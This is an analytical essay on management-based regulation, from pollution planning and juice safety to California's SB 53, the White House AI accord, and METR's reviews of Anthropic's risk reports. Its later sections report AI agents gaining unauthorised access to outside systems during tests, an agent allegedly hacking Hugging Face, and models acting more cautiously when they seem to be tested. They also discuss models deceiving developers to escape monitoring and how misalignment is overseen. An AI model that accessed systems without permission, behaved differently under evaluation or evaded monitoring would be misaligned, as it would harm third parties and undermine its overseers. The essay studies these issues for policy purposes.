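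In March 2026, regulators replaced the 2023 proposal with three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Fed should approve the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026). Regulators had already relaxed the American leverage ratio for the largest banks, partly because they thought it discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds.

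The Fed also runs annual stress tests, in which its own models estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The results affect the bank's capital requirement, so the decisive estimate is the Fed's. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite public comment on its models and scenarios each year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Public comment may expose errors the Fed has missed, but it also gives banks more chance to learn which risks the Fed's models underestimate and to take more of those risks.

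## How much management-based rules reduce harm

A disaster can show how a management-based rule failed, but to learn whether such rules usually reduce harm, researchers have to compare firms that must follow them with similar firms that don't have to. Few have done this. In 2018 the National Academies committee knew of only one study that could support a causal link between a management-based rule and a better outcome. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, an article about federal rules on toxic air pollution, says that researchers often lack both data on individual plants and a credible way to establish what would have happened without the rule.

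### Pollution planning in 14 American states

The committee knew of only one study, on toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used the fact that 14 states adopted management-based rules for these chemicals in the 1990s while others did not. The rules required each manufacturer to review its production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk, but set no limit on pollution.

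Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants under the rules with changes at plants elsewhere. Suppose average releases fall from 100 tons to 60 in states with a rule, and from 100 tons to 80 in the others. Only 20 tons of the 40-ton drop count as an effect of the rule, because releases would probably have fallen by the other 20 without it.

Plants under the planning rules reduced their releases by about 30 percent compared with the others. They were also more likely to have changed their processes to create less waste, which is what planning rules are meant to achieve. However, the National Academies committee reports that after six years the regulated plants no longer showed a statistically significant improvement. Some may have made the easy changes first and then treated planning as paperwork. Plants in other states may also have caught up.

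This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do, at least for a few years. But the states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may have differed in ways that Bennear's statistical controls missed. A regulator could get a firmer answer by randomly choosing which plants come under a new rule first, much as researchers randomly assigned plants to new audit rules in Gujarat.

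### Plants that report their own pollution

Bennear took the release figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which plants report their own pollution. Bui (2011) points out in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* that regulators cannot check whether the reports are accurate. A planning rule might therefore change what plants report without changing how much they pollute.

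Reported releases can make a plant's improvement look smaller or larger than it was. A plant that studies its processes may discover releases it had overlooked and report more, which would hide a real improvement. It may also learn which estimation methods give lower figures. In Gujarat, more honest audits raised reported pollution while actual pollution fell, so anyone who saw only the reports would have concluded that the reform had backfired.

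Firms can also avoid the rules, since many apply only above a threshold quantity of a chemical. The National Academies committee cites a study of another planning rule, on chemical accidents, which found that some small firms stored chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold. This increased the risk because some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions. Even accurate figures would measure pounds released, which is only a rough guide to harm because some chemicals are far more toxic than others.

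### Smaller and less certain gains

Bui studied state pollution-prevention programmes more broadly, using reports from 7,157 plants for 1988 to 2003. Average releases were 39 percent lower after a state adopted a programme than before. After allowing for differences between plants and other changes over time, Bui attributed a reduction of only about 12 percent to the programmes.

The reduction was 24 percent in states that adopted programmes early and 5 percent in those that adopted them late. Bui found strong signs that the benefits of a programme spread to other states, which might help explain why the regulated plants in Bennear's study stopped doing better than the rest.

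Many of these programmes offered technical help, training, grants or awards, or imposed filing fees and penalties for failing to report, without requiring firms to plan. Technical help and training worked best. Bui's results therefore can't isolate the effect of a duty to plan, and some of the gains credited to planning rules may have come from help that states offered at the same time. Bui also attributes a reduction of 65 to 76 percent to the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. That estimate is much harder to accept, because the Act applied to every state at once, leaving none for comparison.

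Bennear's work was one of four studies that Coglianese and Nash discussed in 2006, with results that ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent. The other three did not concern legal duties:

- Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing plants. Those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it reported better results on energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than plants without one, but no difference in air and water emissions or in compliance with the law.
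- Jason Scott Johnston examined a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers. It attracted some 300 firms, but many of their improvements came before the programme began.
- Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied a campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston. The water improved, and they gave much of the credit to government enforcement.

Coglianese and Nash concluded that the gains from management-based strategies were unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. One reason is that a management system may matter less than the attitude of the managers who run it. A consultant at their conference had found that companies that wanted a system got better results from it than companies pressured into having one. If this is generally true, comparing firms with and without such systems will overstate what a law can achieve, because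 a law can't make managers committed to the system it requires.

*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review of research on the systems firms use to obey regulations, similarly finds that firms with certain types of system commit fewer violations, but that the effects are "rather modest".

Studies might also miss some benefits. Small improvements in energy use, waste and spills could add up to a good deal without showing clearly in any one measure, and some changes may have to wait until a company next redesigns a product. But as of 2006, nobody had established whether the benefits justified the costs. By one estimate given at the conference, the paperwork for the federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

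### Illnesses from juice

HACCP, the food industry's system for controlling hazards, has better evidence behind it, at least for juice. In August 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a programme to address illness from fresh juice. Its final rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), made the system compulsory for juice processors.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. Their data came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, rather than from the juice companies. They also measured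 illness directly, while Bennear had to use pounds of chemicals. However, the data begin in 1998, only about three years before the final rule, so a single bad year could noticeably affect the estimate.

The juice rule required a 100,000-fold cut in microbes as well as a plan, and an official of a food processors' association, quoted by Just Food, said the rule underscored the importance of pasteurisation. A short rule requiring only heat treatment might have prevented many of the same illnesses. Minor and Parrett's study is good evidence for combining a management duty with a measurable result, but it cannot show how much the planning contributed.

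The evidence for other industries is mostly before-and-after comparisons. The National Academies committee reports Coglianese and Lazer's finding that insurance claims for damage at major chemical plants fell by 40 percent in roughly the ten years after federal regulators required safety management there. Foodborne illness also declined, at least at first, after the federal HACCP rules. Coglianese and Lazer warned against assuming that the rules caused either change, and Bui's 39 percent figure illustrates why that assumption is risky.

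### What a decade without a disaster proves

Bennear could detect a 30 percent difference because thousands of plants reported how much they polluted every year. A researcher making the same comparison with oil-well blowouts would record zero for nearly every firm in nearly every year, whether or not the rule worked.

Suppose an industry averages two disasters a decade, and a new rule cuts that to one. If disasters occur independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of having none in a decade is e^(−n), where n is the average number per decade and e is about 2.718. That chance is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, without the rule and e^(−1), or 36.8 percent, with it. The table gives the chances of other outcomes.

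| Disasters in the decade | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| One | 27.1% | 36.8% |
| Two | 27.1% | 18.4% |
| Three or more | 32.3% | 8.0% |

A decade without a disaster is 2.7 times as likely if the rule works as if it does nothing. After such a decade, someone who started out 50 percent confident that the rule works should be 73 percent confident. A sceptic who started at 20 percent should rise only to 40 percent.

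A disaster is even weaker evidence about whether the rule works. The rule in this example prevents half of all disasters, which would be an exceptional result, but at least one would still occur in 63 percent of decades. A decade with exactly one disaster is mild evidence that the rule works, because that outcome is more likely with the rule than without it, though few people would see it that way just after an explosion.

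Researchers would need about a century of records to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this rule's effect, if they accept the conventional 5 percent risk of declaring a useless rule effective. That estimate assumes they knew the old rate exactly and that nothing else changed during that century. They could get more data by combining records from several countries, but countries differ in other ways, as the comparison between American and North Sea oil workers showed.

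The timing of new rules can also make them look better than they are. Governments often act after an unusually bad period. If an industry that averages two disasters a decade has four in one decade, the next will probably be better even if the new rule has no effect.

A period without major accidents can also make old rules look more effective than they are. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, many observers thought American offshore regulation was working well. Weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama said that advances in technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer.

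A new rule may also have little effect at firms that already manage their risks. Most offshore drilling contractors work internationally, and other countries had required them to have management systems for years before the United States did. A study that found a small effect from the American rule would therefore not show that management systems were useless.

### Near misses and other precursors

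Regulators can instead count events that might lead to a disaster, such as gas leaks, small fires and near misses, which are much more common than disasters. For example, Coglianese and Nash report that Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 American chemical plants.

Suppose an offshore industry has 40 gas leaks a year, one leak in 100 ignites, and one fire in 50 destroys a platform. The industry would lose a platform about once in 125 years, so nobody could judge a new rule by waiting for losses. If the rule cut leaks to 20 a year, the improvement would be clear almost immediately.

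Estimating the risk of losing a platform from the number of leaks assumes that the chance of a leak leading to such a loss stays the same. If companies halved the leaks but let their fire protection deteriorate, so that one fire in 25 destroyed a platform instead of one in 50, the danger would be the same as before. Disasters can also begin with something that nobody is counting. BP's injury rate did fall, but it didn't measure the risk of a blowout.

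Norway's offshore regulator has gone furthest with this approach, combining reports of lost well control, fires, gas leaks and other events into a weighted index of major-accident risk. The index suggested that the likelihood of a major accident had fallen by about 50 percent over a decade. The National Academies committee noted that major accidents are too rare for anyone to verify this estimate. Even if the estimate is right, nobody knows how much of the fall came from Norway's management-based rules.

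Because precursors may track major accidents only loosely, the committee recommended them for monitoring the effect of rules but doubted that they could serve as legal limits. The American offshore regulator has arranged for the government's transport statistics bureau to run a confidential, voluntary system for reporting near misses. Confidentiality should make people more willing to report, but a voluntary count can rise or fall with the number of people who report, so it is more useful for finding hazards than for measuring a rule's success. If reporting were compulsory and the count carried penalties, organisations might manipulate the data, as they sometimes do when they collect data on their own performance.

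### Arguing from famous failures

Investigators write reports on disasters, but usually not on accidents that a management system prevented. Anyone who judges such systems by accident reports will therefore see mostly failures.

Accident reports also lack a comparison with firms that have had no disaster. Suppose investigators find neglected safety procedures at nine out of ten firms that have had a disaster. If nine out of ten firms without a disaster also neglect their procedures, neglect does not help predict disasters. If only two in ten do, a firm that neglects its procedures is about 36 times as likely to have a disaster as one that follows them. The accident reports would be the same in both cases, so someone has to inspect firms without a disaster to find out which is true.

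Other kinds of regulation have also failed. American pipeline regulators relied heavily on prescriptive rules until a series of major accidents led them to require management programmes as well. After Deepwater Horizon, critics said that detailed offshore rules had encouraged companies to work through a checklist instead of thinking about their risks. New Zealand wrote its performance-based building standards so vaguely that regulators could not enforce them. A critic could make a case against any type of rule by collecting examples like these.

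Counting the disasters under each type of regulation would not be a fair way to compare them. Regulators tend to choose management-based rules for industries whose hazards are complex and vary from site to site, and those industries would probably have more disasters under any rules.

Investigations are the best way to learn how a system fails. The inquiry into the missing door-plug bolts traced how the absence of one record left inspectors with paperwork that looked complete. Comparing accident rates could not have revealed this. A single case can also disprove a claim that a required management system guarantees safety. But even many investigations would not show how often these systems fail, or whether another kind of rule would have reduced harm more.

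Canada's audit of railway oversight found that Transport Canada had missed most of its planned audits. Because it covered all the federal railways, most of which had had no disaster like the Lac-Mégantic derailment, it shows how the regulator normally worked better than the investigation of that derailment alone.

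## Process duties for AI developers

Although the evidence for process duties is thin, governments have chosen them for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. California and the European Union require these companies to plan how they will control severe risks, but let the companies choose most of the precautions. Six large companies have made similar promises to the White House.

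Many developers already had a frontier safety framework, a written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. The framework typically lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if a model has them.

### The argument for a leash

Regulators can write a fixed rule when the products they regulate are alike, change slowly and cause harm in well-understood ways. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets none of these conditions. Companies use it to drive cars, recommend videos and sort job applications, and people use a single language model for research, coding and much else. Developers also keep updating their systems, and small changes in training can greatly alter the results. No single design standard would cover a car that hits a pedestrian, a social media feed that shows a child material about suicide,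 and hiring software that prefers men.

A fixed rule can also fail at its own narrow purpose. A ban on using race as a variable is meant to prevent discrimination, but a model can still learn to discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race. The ban could even stop a developer from detecting this discrimination.

Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails and management duties to a leash, which allows movement but works only while somebody holds it. Under their proposal, a developer would document what its system is for, look for ways it could fail, test it and keep monitoring it after release. The tests might include red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. One of their examples is a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her,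 and the human supervisor was distracted. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

Coglianese and Crum attach conditions to this proposal. The duties should apply where a system could do serious harm, and a regulator can start by asking whether a human doing the same task would need regulating. Requirements should be stricter for general-purpose models and for developers whose methods have already caused trouble. Those developers might need a regulator's approval for their plans. The regulator also has to keep checking on firms, which may otherwise only "go through the motions". Auditors need information about how a system was built and how it runs. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for well-understood hazards. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to give a crisis line number when a user asks how to harm themselves.

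Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger for AI as a whole than for frontier developers. Coglianese and Lazer recommended management-based rules partly because firms differ, as the 600 American owners of hazardous-liquid pipelines do. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a well-staffed regulator could learn how each of them works. But these models have many different uses, and their abilities change within months, so a detailed rule would soon be out of date. Coglianese and Crum cite the studies of state pollution planning and juice safety as evidence that management duties work, but neither concerned rare catastrophes.

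### Organisation, behaviour or harm

To assess whether an AI developer is acting safely, an official can examine the company's organisation, its models' behaviour, or the harm those models have caused. The main rules for frontier developers focus on the organisation. The table classifies these rules using the National Academies' four-type grid.

| Instrument | Type of rule | What somebody checks | Legally binding? |
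|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, framework duty | Management-based | Whether the developer publishes a plan and follows it | Yes |
| California's SB 53, reports and incident notices | Disclosure, which the grid does not cover | Whether the developer reported truthfully and on time | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Management-based | The risk-management process for a high-risk system | Yes |
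| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Prescriptive | Whether anyone uses AI for a banned purpose, such as social scoring | Yes |
| White House accord | Management-based in content | Internal controls, through auditors and board committees | No |
| Lawsuits over damage | Closest to a general duty | The harm and who is responsible for it | Yes |

The table contains no performance-based rules. Neither SB 53 nor the accord sets a score that a frontier model must reach on a safety test. Such a rule is easier to write when the AI does one narrow task. Coglianese and Crum think regulators could reasonably require a car's AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent test.

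Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. A legal limit based on test results would have to allow for this.

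Courts deal with harm after it happens. OpenAI faces a class action over one of its AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer misuse and argue that the agent's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

Outside evaluators have mostly examined models, although the laws concentrate on organisations. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that developers commissioned outside tests of particular abilities and safeguards. It found little evidence that anyone independently checked how the companies were governed or whether they followed their own frameworks. Model tests also go out of date fastest, because models and the methods of defeating their safeguards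 keep changing.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident might involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

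The act requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, which can begin well before release. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The act leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer.

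Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the California Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

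The developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident includes injuries that follow the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not meet the definition.

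The act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally and update them each month on the company's response. These rules could matter a great deal, because the state otherwise depends almost entirely on what managers choose to tell it.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the framework. For the smallest company the law classifies as large, that maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

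The framework duty gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be penalised for breaking their own commitments and California has no power to reject a framework for making weak ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a separate "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, called the framework weaker than that policy and said it contained no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both accounts can be true, since a company may sincerely want strict policies and still not want to be fined for departing from them.

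### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 is that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, but that waiting is also dangerous. California therefore trusts developers to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the act, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

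According to the report, California had still not settled some basic questions a year after SB 53 passed: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve much faster than regulators can follow. These recommendations suggest that California has made more progress in setting up a system that relies on developers' own accounts than in finding ways to check them.

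The report is a guide for officials and does not measure whether developers comply. Its contributors know the subject well, but some have since taken jobs with interested parties. One member of the writing group now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, to assess developers and publish annual reports. The office gives New York a way to check companies' claims, though its value will depend on its staff and the information they can access.

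### The European Union's duties

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk as a "continuous iterative process" for as long as the system is in use. They have to consider foreseeable misuse, problems that emerge after release, and how much the people using the system are likely to know about it. Providers of general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice, whose eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their risk processes are adequate. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets each company decide whether its own staff or outsiders do the checking.

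### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point agreement with President Donald Trump. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including controls against unauthorised hacking. The staff responsible for these controls are supposed to have enough power to act. The agreement also calls for outside evaluation and for an independent committee of each company's board to review progress.

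The White House announced no penalties for breaking these promises. Duball reported that Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Complexity is the usual reason for relying on a firm's knowledge, but it also gives reason to doubt that outsiders would notice if the firm neglected its duties. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

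The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

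These dates are in an odd order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit against. The auditors might help write the standards, but then they would be judging their own work. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

### Who the auditors are and what they may see

The White House timetable does not name auditors or specify their qualifications, their access or what they must publish. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. There is also no agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in September 2026.

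Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, suggests what an outside reviewer might see. In September, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators access comparable to their own risk teams', with the right to publish what they find. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis.

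Anthropic can still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be a political and commercial question. She also called the plan to place evaluators inside companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since people who share an office with the staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, shares that worry but thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He argues that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. Access to staff conflicts with independence, because the conversations that inform auditors can also make them sympathetic to the company.

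### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed process documents that a frontier developer has released. Its 186 pages cover February to July 2026. The section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, is structured much like a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The section also includes Claude's review of the argument.

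Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous uses, according to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The disclosure is some evidence that the process works, because a company that never looked for such faults would have had none to disclose, but eleven months is a long time to miss one.

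In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But unlike Anthropic, they reached this view mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This difference matters because limited capability may stop protecting people as models improve.

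Anthropic's public version left out examples that had led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They worked only from the internal risk report, under terms that predated METR's wider access, so they could assess its argument but not test the monitoring.

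### A fourth incident

Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not had to prepare the records for METR.

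### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR had much better access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could leave less time to find and control the dangers of each new model. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It saw internal records and test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

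According to the public risk report, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

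In fairness to Anthropic, 1.97 is less than two, and the private report said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public wording was misleading, even though no number was falsified, because it didn't tell readers how close the figure was to two or that the company thought it might already have passed two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

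METR's estimate was also uncertain. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how much of the increase was due to AI, which is a difficulty for management-based regulation because it relies on firms to understand their own risks.

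Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The commercial reason may be genuine, and publishing the details might speed up a race that many people want to slow, but a regulator could read them in confidence. Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires Anthropic to show a regulator everything it showed METR.

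## Whether the industrial failures count against process rules for AI

The industrial failures give critics of process rules an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the industries that failed, regulators relied on firms' own processes for controlling risk.
2. That reliance caused the failures.
3. The rules for AI developers rely on firms' own processes in the same way.
4. Those rules will therefore probably fail too.

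Researchers who compare AI companies with Boeing or NASA mostly want outsiders to check the companies' processes, not to abolish process rules. The stronger argument, that the industrial failures count against process rules themselves, is still worth testing, because if it is right, better checks may not be enough.

### How far the failed regimes relied on firms

Ample evidence shows that regulators relied on firms, but they did so in different ways. The law required a management system only at the railways and Boeing's factory. The MAX's design had to meet detailed product standards, BP's safety system was voluntary, and the banks' estimates went into a formula that set a legal limit. So not all of these cases count as failures of process rules.

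In each of these failures, the regulator depended on the firm for information that it could not easily get elsewhere. Most regulation of complicated technology also depends on firms in this way. The dependence is a danger in process rules, but prescriptive rules do not remove it. Even the detailed offshore rule on blowout preventers depended on information from BP.

### Normalisation of deviance

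*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains how a firm's processes can fail even when everyone follows them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger. It means an organisation gradually accepts departures from its safety standards because nothing bad has happened yet.

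On earlier shuttle flights, engineers had found erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA had already delayed the launch several times and now expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. Managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

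Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift. Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle, and people mistake past success for evidence of safety. Divisions between departments keep warnings from those who could act on them. Regulators who work closely with a company for years become less independent of it. None of these causes requires anyone to break a rule, so a company can complete every safety process and still drift into disaster.

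*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Fukushima nuclear accident which found that Japan's system of nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while formal compliance continued.

These accounts explain how processes fail, but they do not show that the processes failed because a regulator relied on a firm. NASA was a government agency launching its own spacecraft. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant, another of the cases that Barkett and colleagues examine, had a federal regulator, and a presidential commission blamed both the regulator and the industry for the 1979 accident. If government agencies drift too, changing the type of rule will not necessarily prevent drift.

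Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it likely that AI companies drift too. But if drift is so common, finding it at a company is weak evidence that the company is heading for disaster.

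The studies of German banks and Gujarat's factories are better evidence about causes because they compare similar firms under different rules. Both suggest that relying on a firm can distort what a regulator learns, at least when the firm benefits from the distortion. Neither shows that the distortion caused a disaster. The American juice rule also relied partly on firms' own plans, and it apparently reduced illness.

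### How closely the rules for AI resemble the old ones

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the 737 MAX to argue that letting a company certify its own work creates a dangerous conflict of interest, and that AI auditors must be "genuinely independent third parties". It repeats a version of the misleading 96 percent figure, but Boeing's survey of its authorised staff supports its concern better. The international panel that reviewed the MAX was less opposed to delegation.

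AI rules closely resemble the industrial ones in one important respect, the control they give companies over their own oversight. California lets a developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and the White House accord lets it choose its own auditor. Barkett and colleagues point out that developers write their safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results themselves. Outside evaluators usually need a developer's permission to see anything that ordinary users cannot. Brundage and colleagues note that this may discourage evaluators from publishing findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model. AI developers have more freedom in this respect than Boeing had, because the FAA could overrule Boeing's staff, while California cannot reject a weak framework.

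AI companies may also be better prepared. Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Large developers employ substantial safety teams, and some publish research on how their own models could go wrong. This awareness will not help much if the people who have it cannot delay a release, but it is an advantage the older industries lacked.

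The evidence that AI companies are already drifting is ambiguous. Several safety researchers have resigned, complaining that their employers put products before safety, and companies have repeatedly revised their safety policies. Barkett and colleagues admit that a company learning from experience could look much the same. They suggest that a company that is learning would change its policies in response to new safety information, whereas one that is drifting would change them in response to competitors' actions. Researchers could begin testing this with little effort, because many of the revisions are public.

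### What aircraft engineers know and AI developers do not

Aircraft engineers have agreed standards, long operating records and well-understood physics. Boeing had about five decades of experience with the 737 when it certified the MAX. Engineers can measure the wear on a part. The DO-178C standard also requires them to document aircraft software throughout its life, so that an auditor can trace how it came to work as it does.

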